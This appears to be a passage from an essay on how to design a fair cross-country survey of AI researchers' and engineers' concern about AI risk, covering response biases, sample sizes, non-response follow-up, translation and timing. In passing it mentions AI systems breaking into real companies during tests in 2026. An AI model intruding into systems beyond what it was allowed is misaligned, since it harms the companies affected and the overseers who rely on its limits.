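People also use rating scales differently. Suppose 30% of engineers in each of two countries are extremely worried. In the first country, they all choose 5 out of 5, but in the second country, half of them avoid the extremes and choose 4. A headline about "extreme concern" will give 30% for the first country and 15% for the second. Some respondents also agree with any statement they are shown, which Tahaei and colleagues list as a known survey bias. If 5% of people do this in one country and 20% in another, and 40% of the rest truly agree in both, the surveys will show 43% and 52% agreement.

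Sponsors influence results mainly by choosing which questions to ask. Even if everyone reports the answers honestly, a survey about extinction and a poll about trust in AI services will leave readers with very different ideas of what practitioners worry about.

The dates of the polls matter more for some questions than for others. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. Comparing Chinese timeline forecasts from 2021 with London ones from 2024 would therefore be unwise, but comparing extinction estimates made a year or two apart around that time might have been reasonable.

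Comparing countries using these surveys would be harder to defend now. The Chinese and German surveys on catastrophe had all finished by around the end of April 2024, well before AI systems broke into real companies during tests in 2026. The newer results come mostly from unusual groups, such as American security professionals or the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Comparing a Chinese poll from 2021 with an American one from 2026 would mix up the effects of five years of progress in AI with any difference between the countries.

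### A survey that could compare countries

A fair comparison could be no larger than existing surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, a pollster needs about 400 people in each group. Polling university researchers and company engineers in four countries would take 3,200 usable questionnaires, fewer than the London team analysed. If 14% of those invited finished the survey, as in the AI Impacts survey, the pollster would need to send about 23,000 invitations. At the London rate of 4.3%, the pollster would need to send about 74,000, still fewer than the London team sent.

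Finding the right people would be harder, because the lists would have to include authors who publish only in Chinese, Russian or Portuguese, and engineers who don't publish at all. Professional associations and large employers could supply some names, but employers might refuse, or might agree only if they could see the questions first. The pollsters would also need a way to pay people in every country, which AI Impacts didn't have.

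To measure how non-response affects the results, researchers could randomly pick a few hundred people who hadn't replied and offer them much more money. Grace has suggested something similar. If 14% replied to the original survey and 40% of them were worried, but 30% of the follow-up sample were, the best estimate for everyone would be 0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 30%, or about 31%. Some people would refuse any amount, but the estimate would still be better than a guess.

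Engineers from each country should help write the questions, and other engineers there should talk through their answers before the survey begins. The questions should describe particular events instead of asking about "AI safety". Respondents fluent in both English and the local language could be randomly assigned a version in one or the other. If the two groups answered differently, the translation would be the likely cause.

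The open question should come before any list, since a list could suggest answers. One team fluent in all the languages should sort the answers without knowing which country each came from, as far as the wording allows. For probabilities, half the respondents in each country should give percentages and half should answer "1 in X". The pollsters could then see whether a national difference appeared in both formats.

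A list experiment could check for guarded answers in China and Russia, with a second list on a harmless subject to measure undercounting. With 800 respondents per country, the estimate could be off by about 13 points either way, so it would detect only large-scale concealment. Promising not to collect names and paying respondents without identifying them might do more to encourage honesty.

Respondents in all four countries should answer the survey within the same few weeks, and again a year later. If the Chinese fieldwork ran in June and the American fieldwork in September, one well-publicised accident in August could by itself create a difference between the two countries' results.
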